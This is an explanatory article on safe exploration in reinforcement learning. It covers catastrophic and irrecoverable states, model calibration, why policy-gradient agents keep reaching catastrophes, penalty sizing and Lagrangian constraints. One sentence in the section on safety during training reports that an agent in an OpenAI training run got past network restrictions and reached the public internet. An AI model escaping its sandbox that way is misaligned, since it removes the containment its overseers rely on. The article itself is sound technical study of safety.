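# Model-Based and Model-Free Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning

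## Reinforcement learning and what counts as a catastrophic state

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to act by trying actions and receiving a numerical reward for what follows. Nobody shows it the right action. The method has produced programs that play Go and Atari games and programs that control robots, mostly in simulation, where a mistake only wastes computing time. Errors are part of how the agent learns, but outside a simulator a robot that falls may break a joint, and a car may hit someone.

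Safe exploration is the problem of letting an agent learn without doing things it must never do while learning. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) did much to put the problem on the AI safety agenda, although Hans et al. had already used the name in a 2008 paper on it. One proposed remedy is to have the agent learn to predict where an action leads before taking it. How much this helps depends on what the agent can predict, how early it can predict it, and what the designer means by "never".

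### A grid with water

Take a grid of three rows and five columns. The agent starts at S, the goal is at G, and the squares marked W are water, which the agent must not enter. (One of the tests in AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small test environments from 2017, is much like it.)

```
.  .  .  .  .
.  .  .  .  .
S  W  W  W  G
```

At each step the agent moves one square up, down, left or right, and a move against the edge leaves it where it was. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1, entering the water earns −1, and every other move earns 0. An attempt, called an episode, ends when the agent reaches the goal or enters the water.

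This is a small Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of such tasks. It has a set of states (the squares), a set of actions (the four moves), a transition function $T(s,a)$ that gives the next state when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, a reward function $r(s,a)$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. In the grid each action has exactly one outcome, but in many tasks the outcome is partly random and $T$ gives the probability of each possible next state.

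A policy, written $\pi$, is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The return of an episode is the discounted sum of its rewards,

$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

and the value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the return to expect from state $s$ under policy $\pi$. A close relative, $Q^\pi(s,a)$, is the return to expect after taking action $a$ first and following $\pi$ from then on. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the policy that goes up once, right four times and down once collects its reward on the sixth move, so the start square has a value of $0.9^5$, or about 0.59. A more timid policy that walks along the top row needs eight moves, and its value is about 0.48. The best policy therefore runs right along the shore.

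At first the agent knows none of this and has to explore by taking actions whose results it cannot yet judge. The crudest way is to move at random. From the start square, "right" leads into the water, "up" leads away from it, and the other two moves leave the agent where it is. So in half of all episodes, a randomly moving agent drowns the first time it moves off the start square.

A model-free agent learns a policy or a value function directly from experience and does not predict what the environment will do next. Suppose it keeps a table with one estimate of $Q$ for every pair of square and action, all zero at first. "Up" and "right" then look equally good. The estimate for "right" falls only after the agent has gone right and drowned, and this does not change the estimate for stepping down from the middle row, because each of the four pairs that lead into the water has its own entry. A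 neural network can generalize from one square to similar ones, so an agent that uses one instead of a table may need fewer drownings, but it still has to learn from some drownings or something like them. García and Fernández (2014) make the general point in *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* that, without prior knowledge of the task, an agent that explores at random has to visit an undesirable state before it can label the state undesirable.

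The accidents continue even after the table is correct. In a common scheme called ε-greedy exploration, the agent usually takes the action it rates highest, but takes a random one with some small probability ε. At ε = 0.1, an agent that already knows the best route along the shore still steps into the water in roughly one episode out of ten. García and Fernández warn that a helicopter learning with the same scheme can crash constantly.

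A model-based agent learns a dynamics model, which predicts the next state and reward, and uses the predictions to choose actions or train a policy. This agent could explore the top row, well away from the shore, until its model has learned that "right" adds one to the column and "down" subtracts one from the height. If it is also given the list of water squares, it can predict that "right" from the start square ends in water without ever having tried the move.

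The agent needs a designer to specify which states are forbidden and a model that extends what it learned in safe squares to squares it has not tried. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, argue that engineers can often specify the forbidden states, since they know that a car should not drive on the wrong side of the road and that a patient's blood glucose should not spike. The model must generalize because one that stored the result of each move in each square separately would contain no more information about the shore than the model-free table.

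The same list of water squares would be of little use to a model-free agent, which has no dynamics model and so doesn't know which action leads to which square. A designer can instead give the agent experience of a safe way to behave. García and Fernández start from a safe but mediocre policy and add small random changes to its actions. Without these changes, the helicopter never crashes, but its flying doesn't improve.

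Agents that learn safety from their own safety violations commit many of them, even on tiny problems. Luo and Ma (2022), in *Learning Barrier Certificates*, tested several such methods on an inverted pendulum, a pole the agent must keep upright, whose state is just two numbers. The methods needed at least 80 unsafe runs.

### When it is already too late

A catastrophic state is one that the designer has ruled out, so that entering it even once during training counts as a failure. Other names for roughly this idea include "unsafe state", "error state" and "safety violation". In the grid, the catastrophic states are the three water squares. They are easy to avoid in one respect, because an agent beside the water can always step away, whereas an agent moving at speed may be unable to stop or turn in time.

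Thomas and colleagues illustrate the difference with a car that is approaching a pedestrian and whose agent controls only the accelerator and the brake. To add numbers, suppose the car is travelling at 20 metres per second and can brake at 8 metres per second squared, so it needs 25 metres and 2.5 seconds to stop. The agent can brake in time if the pedestrian is 40 metres away, but not if the pedestrian is 20 metres away. At 20 metres, even with full braking, the car hits the pedestrian about 1.4 seconds later at 9 metres per second. The designer's list does not include this state because no collision has happened yet, even though one is already certain.

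Thomas and colleagues call a state $s$ irrecoverable if it is not itself catastrophic but every possible sequence of actions $a_0, a_1, a_2, \dots$ from $s$ eventually leads to a catastrophic state. Luo and Ma first define a viable state as one from which at least one policy can avoid catastrophic states forever. They then call a state irrecoverable if it is neither catastrophic nor viable.

The designer lists only the catastrophic states. Listing the irrecoverable ones would take knowledge of the brakes, the tyres and the road, which the agent has yet to learn. A model-based agent has to find the irrecoverable states by looking far enough ahead. Thomas and colleagues assume that every irrecoverable state leads to catastrophe within some number of steps $H^*$, whatever the agent does. For the car, $H^*$ is at most the number of steps it needs to stop. If the agent chooses an action ten times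 a second, 25 steps are enough at this speed. An agent that predicts only five steps ahead would first foresee the collision from about 10 metres away, which is 15 metres too late. The assumption is reasonable for cars and falling robots, but it fits slow processes less well, such as a chemical tank that fills for hours after the last valve that could drain it has jammed.

An agent can be trapped without being doomed to a catastrophe. A robot stuck in rubble, for example, may be intact. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, by Moldovan and Abbeel, deals with agents that get trapped. Most guarantees for exploration algorithms assume ergodicity, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other, but real environments seldom have this property. Moldovan and Abbeel built a grid of squares with heights from 1 to 5. The agent could drop down any cliff but climb only one level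 at a time, and it could see only the heights of adjacent squares. R-max, a standard exploration algorithm that heads for whatever is still unknown, got stuck in pits. Their version stepped onto a square only if the heights known so far guaranteed a way back, and it mapped the whole region it could safely reach. A designer who regards a stranded robot as a failure has to include the pits among the catastrophic states.

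### What the model does not know

How reliable the prediction that the car will stop in 25 metres is depends on the data used to make it. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty due to lack of data, and it shrinks as the agent collects more. Uncertainty about the next gust of wind is different because it remains however many gusts the agent has recorded. The usual way to estimate epistemic uncertainty is to train several neural networks on the same data and compare their predictions. Because the networks start with different random parameters and are trained on the data in a different order, their predictions tend to agree where data are plentiful and differ where data are scarce. If the agent has practised braking only at low speed, its networks might agree closely on stopping distances at low speed but predict anything between 20 and 35 metres at 20 metres per second.

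A model that predicts a range is calibrated if the range contains the true value. The model $\hat T$ outputs a set of possible next states, and it is calibrated if $T(s,a) \in \hat T(s,a)$ for every state and every action. (Weather forecasters use the word differently, for probabilities that match long-run frequencies.) The range of 20 to 35 metres contains the true 25, so an agent that plans for the worst case in the range brakes at 35 metres and is safe. A range of 18 to 22 metres is narrower but excludes 25, so an agent that relied on it would brake too late and hit the pedestrian.

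A model can easily be calibrated without being useful. If it predicts that any state could come next, it is always calibrated, but every action might then end in catastrophe, and a cautious agent has no grounds for choosing any of them. Thomas and colleagues expect predictions to be almost this broad far from the data, where the predicted set must be large to contain the true next state. An agent that trusts only calibrated predictions can therefore rule out catastrophe for few actions at first, and for more as it gathers data nearby.

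The harder problem is that nobody can check the condition for every state and action when the model is a set of neural networks. Networks trained on the same data can share the same mistake, in which case their agreement is not evidence that they are right. Luo and Ma, whose safety argument assumes a calibrated model, say they do not offer an end-to-end guarantee, partly because it is so difficult to make worst-case statements about the uncertainty of neural networks.

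### Safe while learning, safe afterwards

A trained policy can be entirely safe even if the agent crashed three hundred times while learning it. Those crashes still matter if they happened on a road rather than in a simulator. Luo and Ma therefore separate violations during training from violations at test time and aim for zero of both. On simple simulated tasks with states described by two to four numbers, they found that earlier methods incurred hundreds of violations before achieving decent rewards.

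The two kinds of safety can conflict. In one of Luo and Ma's tasks, the agent swings a rod and gets more reward the wider it swings, but the angle must stay below 90 degrees. The best policy swings the rod close to that limit, so an agent that keeps a wide margin throughout training collects no data where it needs them most. It ends up with a policy that performs poorly, or one that fails when a disturbance pushes it into states it never visited in training.

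Robotics has come to treat safety during learning and safety during operation as parts of the same requirement. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of learning robots, defines safety as keeping risks within stated limits during both. It notes that a failed attempt may damage an object or leave the robot in a state from which it cannot continue its plan. Problems during training also occur outside robotics. In September 2026, OpenAI stopped a training run after an agent in it got past the company's network restrictions and reached the public internet, according to Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026).

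### How many catastrophes are too many

Luo and Ma argue that reducing safety violations during training may not be enough for robots, medicine and autonomous vehicles, so they aim for none. An agent that starts with no prior knowledge cannot meet this standard. They therefore give theirs an initial policy that is safe but earns almost no reward, then rely on the dynamics model to predict danger.

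Moldovan and Abbeel think nobody can rule out every accident. Their example is a robot helicopter practising a manoeuvre it has seen only a few times. Repairs are expensive, but the helicopter has to vary its flying to improve, so Moldovan and Abbeel accept some low probability of a crash. García and Fernández use a definition of risk from Geibel and Wysotzki that fits this view. The risk of a state under a policy is the probability that an agent starting there and following the policy ends in an error state.

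The probability of a crash should be stated with the period it covers, because a small risk per episode adds up over training. At a risk of one in a thousand per episode, the expected number of crashes over 10,000 training episodes is ten, and the chance of having none is below one in 20,000. To keep the risk over the whole of training to one per cent, the designer would have to keep the risk per episode to about one in a million.

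The most widely used formulation drops the question of whether a catastrophe happens and adds up costs instead. A constrained Markov decision process is an ordinary one with a second signal, a cost $c(s,a)$, and a budget $d$:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}^\pi\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}^\pi\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d$$

The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return among those whose expected total cost stays within the budget. Moldovan and Abbeel similarly maximise one expectation while keeping another above a bound, but their expectations also average over the agent's uncertainty about its environment. They show that when the transition probabilities are known, the problem becomes a linear program, which computers solve efficiently. When the agent is unsure of them, the problem is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient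 general method is known.

A budget suits wear and tear. Hard stops wear down brake pads by an amount that varies from trip to trip, and a garage can replace the pads. A fleet owner pays the average, so the average is the right thing to limit. Moldovan and Abbeel describe a similar case, a chemical plant that experiments with its settings while in production, where safety means that revenue still covers expenses.

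A constraint on expected cost lets safe trips offset fatal collisions, though careful driving on one trip does not make up for a death on another. If each collision has a cost of 1 and the budget is 0.001 per trip, an agent that kills ten pedestrians over 10,000 trips has kept within its constraint. A policy that incurs a cost of 1 on every trip also has the same expected cost as one that incurs 1,000 on one trip in every thousand and nothing on the rest. García and Fernández likewise object that maximising the expected return does not necessarily prevent rare, large losses.

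In principle, the formula can express the stricter standards too. If entering a catastrophic state incurs a cost of 1 and ends the episode, all other costs are 0, and costs are not discounted, the expected cost is the probability of a catastrophe. Setting $d = 0$ then rules catastrophes out. But an agent that estimates its expected cost from the costs it has incurred learns nothing about catastrophes until it has had one, which is why Luo and Ma conclude that methods of this kind cannot reach zero violations in training. The constraint also applies to the policy that solves the problem, so the policies the agent tries before finding it may violate the constraint unless the algorithm enforces the budget at every step of learning.

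## Why policy-gradient agents reach catastrophic states

Policy-gradient algorithms are model-free methods that adjust the policy directly, making an action more likely if a high return followed it and less likely if a low return did. Engineers use them to train robots, game-playing programs and large language models. Nothing in the basic method keeps an agent out of a catastrophic state, and a penalty for entering one works less well than one might expect. The problem is partly arithmetic and partly due to the neural networks that represent the policy.

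### A single update

The oldest of these algorithms is REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams introduced in 1992. The policy $\pi_\theta$ depends on parameters $\theta$, such as the weights of a neural network. The agent plays $N$ episodes with its current policy. For every step $t$ of every episode $i$ it then works out $G_{i,t}$, the return from that step onward, and estimates how the parameters should change:

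$$\hat g = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t} G_{i,t}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t}), \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,\hat g$$

The gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ gives a direction for changing the parameters that makes action $a$ more likely in state $s$. The update moves the parameters in this direction if the return is positive and in the opposite direction if it is negative. The learning rate $\eta$ scales the step.

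The transition function $T$ does not appear in the formula, so the agent can learn without a model. The probability of an episode is a product of the policy's probabilities and the environment's. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum, and the environment's terms drop out of the gradient because they do not depend on $\theta$.

In the earlier grid with water, suppose an agent starts with all four moves equally likely in every square. Its policy is a softmax, so each action's probability is proportional to the exponential of a number called its logit. In its first episode the agent goes up, then right, then down into the water. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the returns from the three steps are −0.81, −0.9 and −1. At a learning rate of 0.1, the update lowers the probability of the fatal move from 25% to 23.2%. It also lowers the probability of going up from the start square to 23.5%, although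 going up was correct. One episode is not enough to identify which of the three moves was to blame. REINFORCE averages out such errors over many episodes, and in this grid some of those episodes end in the water.

### The penalty comes with the catastrophe

The policy-gradient estimator sums only over actions the agent has taken, so even a penalty of a million has no effect on the policy until the agent incurs it. Until then, updates for other actions raise or lower the probability of the fatal action regardless of how dangerous it is.

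In an example that can be solved by hand, an agent repeatedly chooses between a safe action that earns 0 and a fatal action that earns $-C$. The policy is a softmax over two logits, $p$ is the probability of the fatal action, and the agent updates after every trial.

A safe trial has a return of zero, so only catastrophes change the policy. Each one lowers the fatal logit by $\eta C(1-p)$ and raises the safe one by the same amount, so the difference between them falls by $2\eta C(1-p)$. With $\eta = 0.1$, $C = 1$ and $p$ starting at 0.5, the agent needs about 40 catastrophes to reduce $p$ to 0.001.

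A catastrophe happens with probability $p$ on each trial. For small $p$, the expected change per trial is therefore about $-2\eta C p^2$, which gives

$$p \approx \frac{1}{2\eta C t}, \qquad \text{catastrophes so far} \approx \frac{\ln t}{2\eta C} + \text{constant}$$

With the numbers above, the expected course of learning is roughly this:

| Probability of the fatal action | Catastrophes so far | Trials so far |
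|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 16 | 70 |
| 0.01 | 28 | 500 |
| 0.001 | 40 | 5,000 |
| 0.0001 | 51 | 50,000 |
| 0.00001 | 63 | 500,000 |

Each further tenfold reduction in $p$ requires 11 or 12 more catastrophes and ten times as many trials. Catastrophes become rarer but never stop, because $p$ stays constant between catastrophes and is never zero.

Most implementations subtract a baseline, an estimate of the average return, from each return, so the agent also learns a little from the trials it survives. The baseline does not alter the expected change per trial, so $p$ still shrinks like $1/t$. The agent also has to learn the baseline, and it learns how bad the fatal action is by taking it.

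### A probability that never reaches zero

A softmax gives every action some probability, however low its logit. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020) proved in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* that the slow decline also occurs beyond the two-action example. For rewards between 0 and 1 and learning rates up to 1, the gap between a softmax policy's expected return and the best possible return eventually shrinks no faster than $1/t$, even when the agent follows the exact gradient rather than a sampled estimate. In the two-action example, this gap is $Cp$.

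This is respectable for learning efficiency. In *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, Lattimore (2026) showed that when agents learn from random samples, with one state and several actions, the total reward they lose through inferior actions grows at most logarithmically with the number of trials, provided the learning rate is small enough. *A Short Note on Soft-max and Policy Gradients in Bandits Problems* (2020) adds that the action probabilities should not converge faster than $1/t$, since logarithmic loss is known to be the best rate for such problems. An agent that gave up on actions sooner would sometimes abandon a good one after a run of bad luck. But if the inferior action is fatal, the same logarithmic growth applies to the number of deaths.

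Many implementations also add an entropy bonus, an extra reward for keeping the policy random, so that the agent doesn't settle on one action too early. With a bonus of strength $\tau$, Mei and colleagues show, the best policy in a one-state problem is a softmax of the rewards divided by $\tau$. In the two-action example this puts a floor under the probability of the fatal action:

$$p_{\min} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{C/\tau}}$$

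The floor depends on the size of the penalty relative to the bonus. For $C = 1$ and $\tau = 0.2$ it is 0.67%. An agent at this floor has about seven catastrophes in every thousand trials, and its total grows in proportion to $t$ instead of $\ln t$. At $\tau = 0.1$ the floor is about 0.005%, and at $\tau = 0.01$ it is too small to matter.

*Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) extended this to problems with many states. With an entropy bonus, no finite penalty makes the random policy completely safe, although a large enough penalty can make the risk arbitrarily small. Above some finite penalty, the most likely action in each state is safe. A designer can therefore deploy a safe policy by always taking the most likely action after training, but the agent has to sample its actions while it learns, so it still risks unsafe ones.

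The bonus can also steer agents away from danger. When Massiani and colleagues trained agents on a grid with three cliff squares in the bottom row, a stronger bonus moved the preferred route further from the cliff, because an agent next to it has fewer safe moves to choose among and so collects less of the bonus. On a simulated pendulum and a one-legged hopping robot, agents trained with a stronger bonus coped better with noise added to their actions after training. But when the bonus was too strong, some of the hopping robots stood still.

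### Small risks over many steps

The chance of at least one catastrophe in $T$ steps, with a risk of $p$ at each, is

$$1-(1-p)^T$$

A 1% risk of catastrophe per step compounds to about 18% over 20 steps and 87% over 200. To keep the risk over a 1,000-step episode to 1%, an agent needs a per-step risk of about one in 100,000. The agent in the two-action example would have had about 63 catastrophes by the time its risk fell to that level.

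An agent can also reduce its risk by passing through fewer dangerous states. In the grid, the agent can move into the water from four squares, and the short route along the shore passes through all of them. If the agent makes the fatal move 1% of the time in each of these squares and otherwise keeps to its route, it drowns in 3.9% of episodes. The longer route along the top row includes only one of these squares, the start, so the agent drowns in 1% of episodes.

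The short route has four times the risk of the top row, but its value is still higher, 0.54 against 0.46, because it reaches the goal sooner. The agent would prefer the top row only if the penalty for drowning, now 1, were above about 4. With these rewards, an agent that maximises its return is therefore right to choose the riskier route.

### Batches without a catastrophe

REINFORCE estimates the gradient by averaging over a batch of samples, and a rare event is missing from most batches. *Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Barke, 2026) analyzes this effect for language models that seldom produce a correct answer, and the same arithmetic applies to rare failures. If an outcome has probability $q$, a batch of $N$ independent samples misses it with probability $(1-q)^N$. When it appears once, it contributes $1/(Nq)$ times as much to the gradient estimate as it does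 on average.

With a catastrophe probability of $q = 0.001$ and batches of 100 samples, about nine in ten batches contain no catastrophe, so their updates don't account for the danger. A batch with one catastrophe gives it ten times its proper weight. The updates are correct on average, but no individual update matches that average. Kim and Barke warn that a single rare sample can dominate its batch and change the parameters abruptly.

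*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) bounds how clear the policy-gradient signal from a rare event can be. When the reward is zero except on an event of probability $\varepsilon$, the average gradient in any direction is at most $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ times its root-mean-square size in a single sample. For an event that happens once in a thousand samples, this ratio is at most about 0.03. A larger penalty doesn't change the ratio, because it scales the signal and the noise equally.

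Some recent work treats rare failures mainly as a nuisance. In *Delightful Policy Gradient*, Osband (2026) studied a problem with one correct action among a hundred. Late in training, the wrong actions had become rare, but each one still caused a large parameter update in an unhelpful direction. Osband shrinks the update for an unlikely action that turned out badly, arguing that the policy already avoids it and that making it even less likely has limited value. The method learned faster than its competitors on image classification, sequence tasks and simulated control.

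That reasoning suits tasks where a mistake does little harm, but even a 0.1% chance of taking a catastrophic action matters a great deal. In the two-action example, with $C = 1$ and $p = 0.001$, Osband's rule would multiply the update after a catastrophe by about 0.001. The agent would need about a thousand catastrophes to learn what plain REINFORCE learns from one.

An agent can also lose what it has learned once informative outcomes become rare. In *Zero Collapse*, Kumar, Areyan Viqueira and Greenwald (2026) trained agents to bid in repeated auctions with a sharp threshold between winning and losing. REINFORCE agents improved substantially, then began making bids that earned almost nothing because they sampled too few of the outcomes that could have corrected them. Controlling the size of the updates helped, but some agents of a related type still collapsed.

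### Forgetting

In the two-action example, nothing raises $p$ again after a catastrophe has lowered it. A neural network gives no such assurance, because the same weights determine the policy in every state. An update that improves play in one state can raise the probability of a fatal action in another. Catastrophic forgetting is the name for this loss of earlier learning, as *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines it: a model loses knowledge it had acquired after it learns something new. ("Catastrophic" here describes the loss of knowledge and has nothing to do with catastrophic states.)

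A careful agent is especially prone to forgetting a catastrophe, because once it avoids the danger, its new batches contain no examples of it. REINFORCE also discards each batch after use, since the formula requires samples from the current policy, so an old catastrophe doesn't affect later updates. The probability of the fatal action can then drift upwards until the agent tries it again.

In the two-action example, suppose that updates elsewhere in the network raise the logit difference by $\delta$ per trial. Catastrophes lower it by about $2\eta C p$ per trial on average, so the two effects balance at $p \approx \delta/(2\eta C)$. With $\eta = 0.1$, $C = 1$ and $\delta = 0.0001$, the agent settles at one catastrophe in every 2,000 trials. Real drift is less regular, but any steady upward drift keeps the rate from falling to zero.

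*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) reports the classic experiment on this question. It defines one outcome as catastrophic in each of three Atari games: moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting the agent's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level in Road Runner. Agents without supervision had more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. In Pong, the count mostly reflects how often an agent enters that area when it has no reason to avoid it, since the ordinary game has no penalty for doing so. The other two games did give the agents a reason to avoid catastrophes, but the agents did not become good enough to act on it.

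Saunders and colleagues gave a second group of agents a large negative reward for each catastrophe. For the first few hours, a person also blocked every catastrophic action; after that, only the penalty remained. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than the most reward an agent could get in an episode, so no amount of reward could make up for a catastrophe. These agents caused far fewer catastrophes than the unsupervised ones, but the rate did not appear to be heading for zero in any of the three games. The Space Invaders result is weaker evidence about policy gradients, because the agent there learned a value function and the software clipped all rewards to +1 or −1, which ruled out a large penalty.

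To find out why the catastrophes continued, Saunders and colleagues studied another Pong agent, trained with A3C, a policy-gradient algorithm that also learns a value function. A blocker, a classifier trained to imitate the human overseer, stopped the agent's catastrophic actions, and the researchers counted the attempts. The agent had mastered the game but still attempted a catastrophe about once every 100,000 frames, or once every hundred episodes.

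Saunders and colleagues tested whether the randomness of the policy or continued learning caused the agent to reach catastrophic states. They had the agent always take its most probable action in one test, set the learning rate to zero in another, and made both changes in a third.

| Choice of action | Learning rate | Attempted catastrophes per episode (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Random, from the policy | 0.0001 | 0.012 (0.004) |
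| Always the most probable | 0.0001 | 0.079 (0.017) |
| Random, from the policy | 0 | 0.003 (0.001) |
| Always the most probable | 0 | 0 (0) |

Removing the randomness while the agent went on learning raised the rate of catastrophic attempts more than sixfold. Keeping the randomness but stopping the learning cut the original rate by three quarters, and only the agent with neither randomness nor continued learning made no attempts. The sixfold rise probably occurred because, once forgetting has made the fatal action the agent's top choice, an agent without randomness takes it every time, whereas a random one takes it only some of the time. Saunders and colleagues also found that the probability the trained agent's network assigned to a catastrophic action varied between $10^{-9}$ and 0.3.

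They conclude that forgetting was the main cause. The test shows that continued learning caused most of the damage in this game, but it does not fully separate forgetting from other ways an update can spoil a policy, such as the abrupt changes Kim and Barke describe. The entropy bonus is unlikely to be the cause because its strength was 0.01 and the penalty was above 46, so by the two-action formula the floor would have been far too low to notice.

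Newer algorithms still forget earlier tasks as they learn new ones. *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes agents that learned four parking tasks in sequence, with 500,000 steps on each. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used policy-gradient method, lost its skill at perpendicular parking after the switch to diagonal parking. Drama, a model-based agent, lost it too, so learning a model does not by itself prevent forgetting. Soft actor-critic (SAC), which stores past experience and trains on it repeatedly, kept the skill as long as enough samples of the old task remained in storage.

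Researchers disagree about how much language models forget under reinforcement learning. *RL's Razor* (2025) reports that they forget less than models that learn from fixed examples, and attributes this to training on the model's own current outputs. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) found forgetting across several reinforcement learning methods in models that process images and text, and disputes that reinforcement learning is inherently resistant to it. The two results are compatible, since a method can cause less forgetting than another and still cause some. Both papers study models that switch from one task to another, whereas the Pong agent forgot while it was still playing the same game.

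Lan, Vasan and Mahmood (2025) note in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning by Reducing Forgetting with Elephant Activation Functions* that researchers do not fully understand which properties of a network lead to forgetting. Lan et al. reduced forgetting by changing the function that each artificial neuron applies to its input, but they did so in agents that learn value functions, not in policy-gradient agents.

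### Why not a very large penalty?

In the two-action example, a very large penalty would prevent almost all catastrophes after the first. With $C = 100$, the first catastrophe reduces $p$ from 0.5 to about 0.00005. The agent still has to experience that first catastrophe to learn from it.

In the grid, a large penalty for drowning can make the agent more likely to drown on its first move. Suppose the penalty is 100 and the agent again goes up, right and down into the water. The update nearly eliminates the fatal move, but it also cuts the probability of the first move, up, from 25% to 0.01%, because that move preceded the drowning too. The other three moves from the start square share the remaining probability. One of them leads straight into the water, so the agent's chance of drowning on its first move rises from 25% to 33%.

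A smaller learning rate would limit the damage from a large penalty, but the agent would then need more catastrophes to learn. PPO instead stops lowering a sampled action's probability once an update has reduced it by a set fraction, often 20%. If this limit works as intended, a fatal action loses about a fifth of its probability per catastrophe, however large the penalty, so each tenfold reduction takes about ten catastrophes.

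Similar problems occur in real tasks. *TherapyGym* (2026) used GRPO, a policy-gradient method for language models, to train therapy chatbots with a penalty for unsafe replies. Without the penalty, the rate of safety violations rose from 0.13 to 0.43. Penalties of 0.2 and 1.0 often made the total reward negative early on, destabilised the updates and left the model too little room to explore. The developers settled on 0.1. According to *CSPO* (2026), which proposes a different way to enforce constraints, large penalties can increase the variance of the gradient and make agents overly cautious.

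Finding the right penalty size takes trial and error, and each trial is a training run with its own safety violations. *HASARD* (2025), a benchmark for vision-based agents, tests PPO with costs subtracted from the reward at four scales between 0.1 and 2.0. The results varied widely, lower cost always came with lower reward, and no setting could guarantee a given safety budget. *ROSARL* (2023) looks for the smallest penalty that still minimises the probability of reaching unsafe states, since larger penalties may slow learning. Constrained policy gradients adjust the penalty automatically during training.

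Irrecoverable states make it harder to choose a penalty. The agent makes its mistake when it enters one, but it receives the penalty only when the catastrophe happens, so the penalty is discounted over the steps in between. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and 25 steps, a penalty of 100 is worth about 7 at the moment of the mistake. Massiani and colleagues show that the required penalty grows exponentially with the length of the longest path an agent can take through irrecoverable states. They advise against choosing an enormous penalty, because very large penalties can make neural network training numerically unstable.

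The best results for large penalties come from *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026), which trained SAC agents with a low and a high penalty and tested each trained policy on 1,000 episodes. In a task where a simulated vehicle had to stay in its lane, 1.8% of episodes were free of violations with the low penalty and 100% with the high one. The high penalty also made the agent more cautious, which raised its typical sideways error from 0.53 to 1.11 metres. For a simulated quadrotor flying a loop under a ceiling, the share of episodes without a violation rose from 47.3% to 99.9%, and the position error grew only from 1.00 to 1.14 metres. A large penalty can thus produce a safe or nearly safe policy by the end of training, but these figures exclude the violations the agents learned from along the way.

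## Safety methods that learn no model of the environment

The most common model-free safety method has the algorithm set the size of the penalty for catastrophes, so the designer doesn't have to guess it. Other methods restrict how much one update can change the policy, learn to recognise dangerous actions, or keep the policy away from the safety limit from the start. These methods differ in what the designer has to supply beforehand and in whether they limit violations during training or only aim for a safe policy at the end.

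### A penalty that adjusts itself

Lagrangian methods address the constrained problem from earlier, in which the agent maximises its expected return $J_r$ while its expected total cost $J_c$ stays within a budget $d$. They charge the agent a price $\lambda$, the Lagrange multiplier, for each unit of cost. The policy ascends the gradient of $J_r - \lambda J_c$, and the price follows the rule

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \alpha\,(J_c - d)\big)$$

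where $\alpha$ is a learning rate. The price rises while cost exceeds the budget and falls while cost is below it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, calls $\lambda$ a learned price of constraint violation and notes that engineers can add it to PPO or SAC with little extra code. The designer supplies a cost signal and a budget, and the agent needs no safe policy to start from.

This method's weakness is its timing. Suppose a delivery robot earns more reward by driving faster, gaining one unit for each additional expected collision. It makes 100 trips per batch, with a budget of two collisions. After each batch, the algorithm updates $\lambda$ with $\alpha = 0.2$. The policy update then changes the expected number of collisions by $1-\lambda$, but the number cannot fall below zero. The robot starts by driving so slowly that it hits nothing.

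| Batch | Expected collisions | $\lambda$ after the batch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 0 |
| 4 | 3.0 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 3.8 | 0.56 |
| 6 | 4.2 | 1.01 |
| 7 | 4.2 | 1.45 |
| 8 | 3.8 | 1.81 |
| 9 | 3.0 | 2.00 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 2.00 |
| 13 | 0 | 1.03 |
| 18 | 2.9 | 0.28 |

The correct value of $\lambda$ is 1, because the penalty for collisions then exactly cancels the extra reward from driving faster. But $\lambda$ stays at zero until the robot has exceeded its collision limit in batch 4, and the robot keeps speeding up until $\lambda$ reaches 1 after batch 6. Over batches 4 to 9 it has about 22 collisions, when the limit is 12. By then $\lambda$ is twice its correct value, so the robot slows down until it gets no extra reward. Then $\lambda$ falls, and the robot exceeds its limit again in batch 18.

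In this example the swings never die out, because every extra collision adds the same reward. They would shrink if the gains diminished. Over a full swing $\lambda$ returns to about where it began, so collisions average about two per batch. The robot meets its budget on average but exceeds it about half the time. Many theoretical guarantees also allow violations during training. *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes* (Ni and Kamgarpour, 2023) compares six earlier policy-gradient algorithms. Five guarantee only that the violation is small or zero on average over training, and the sixth guarantees only that the last policy is safe.

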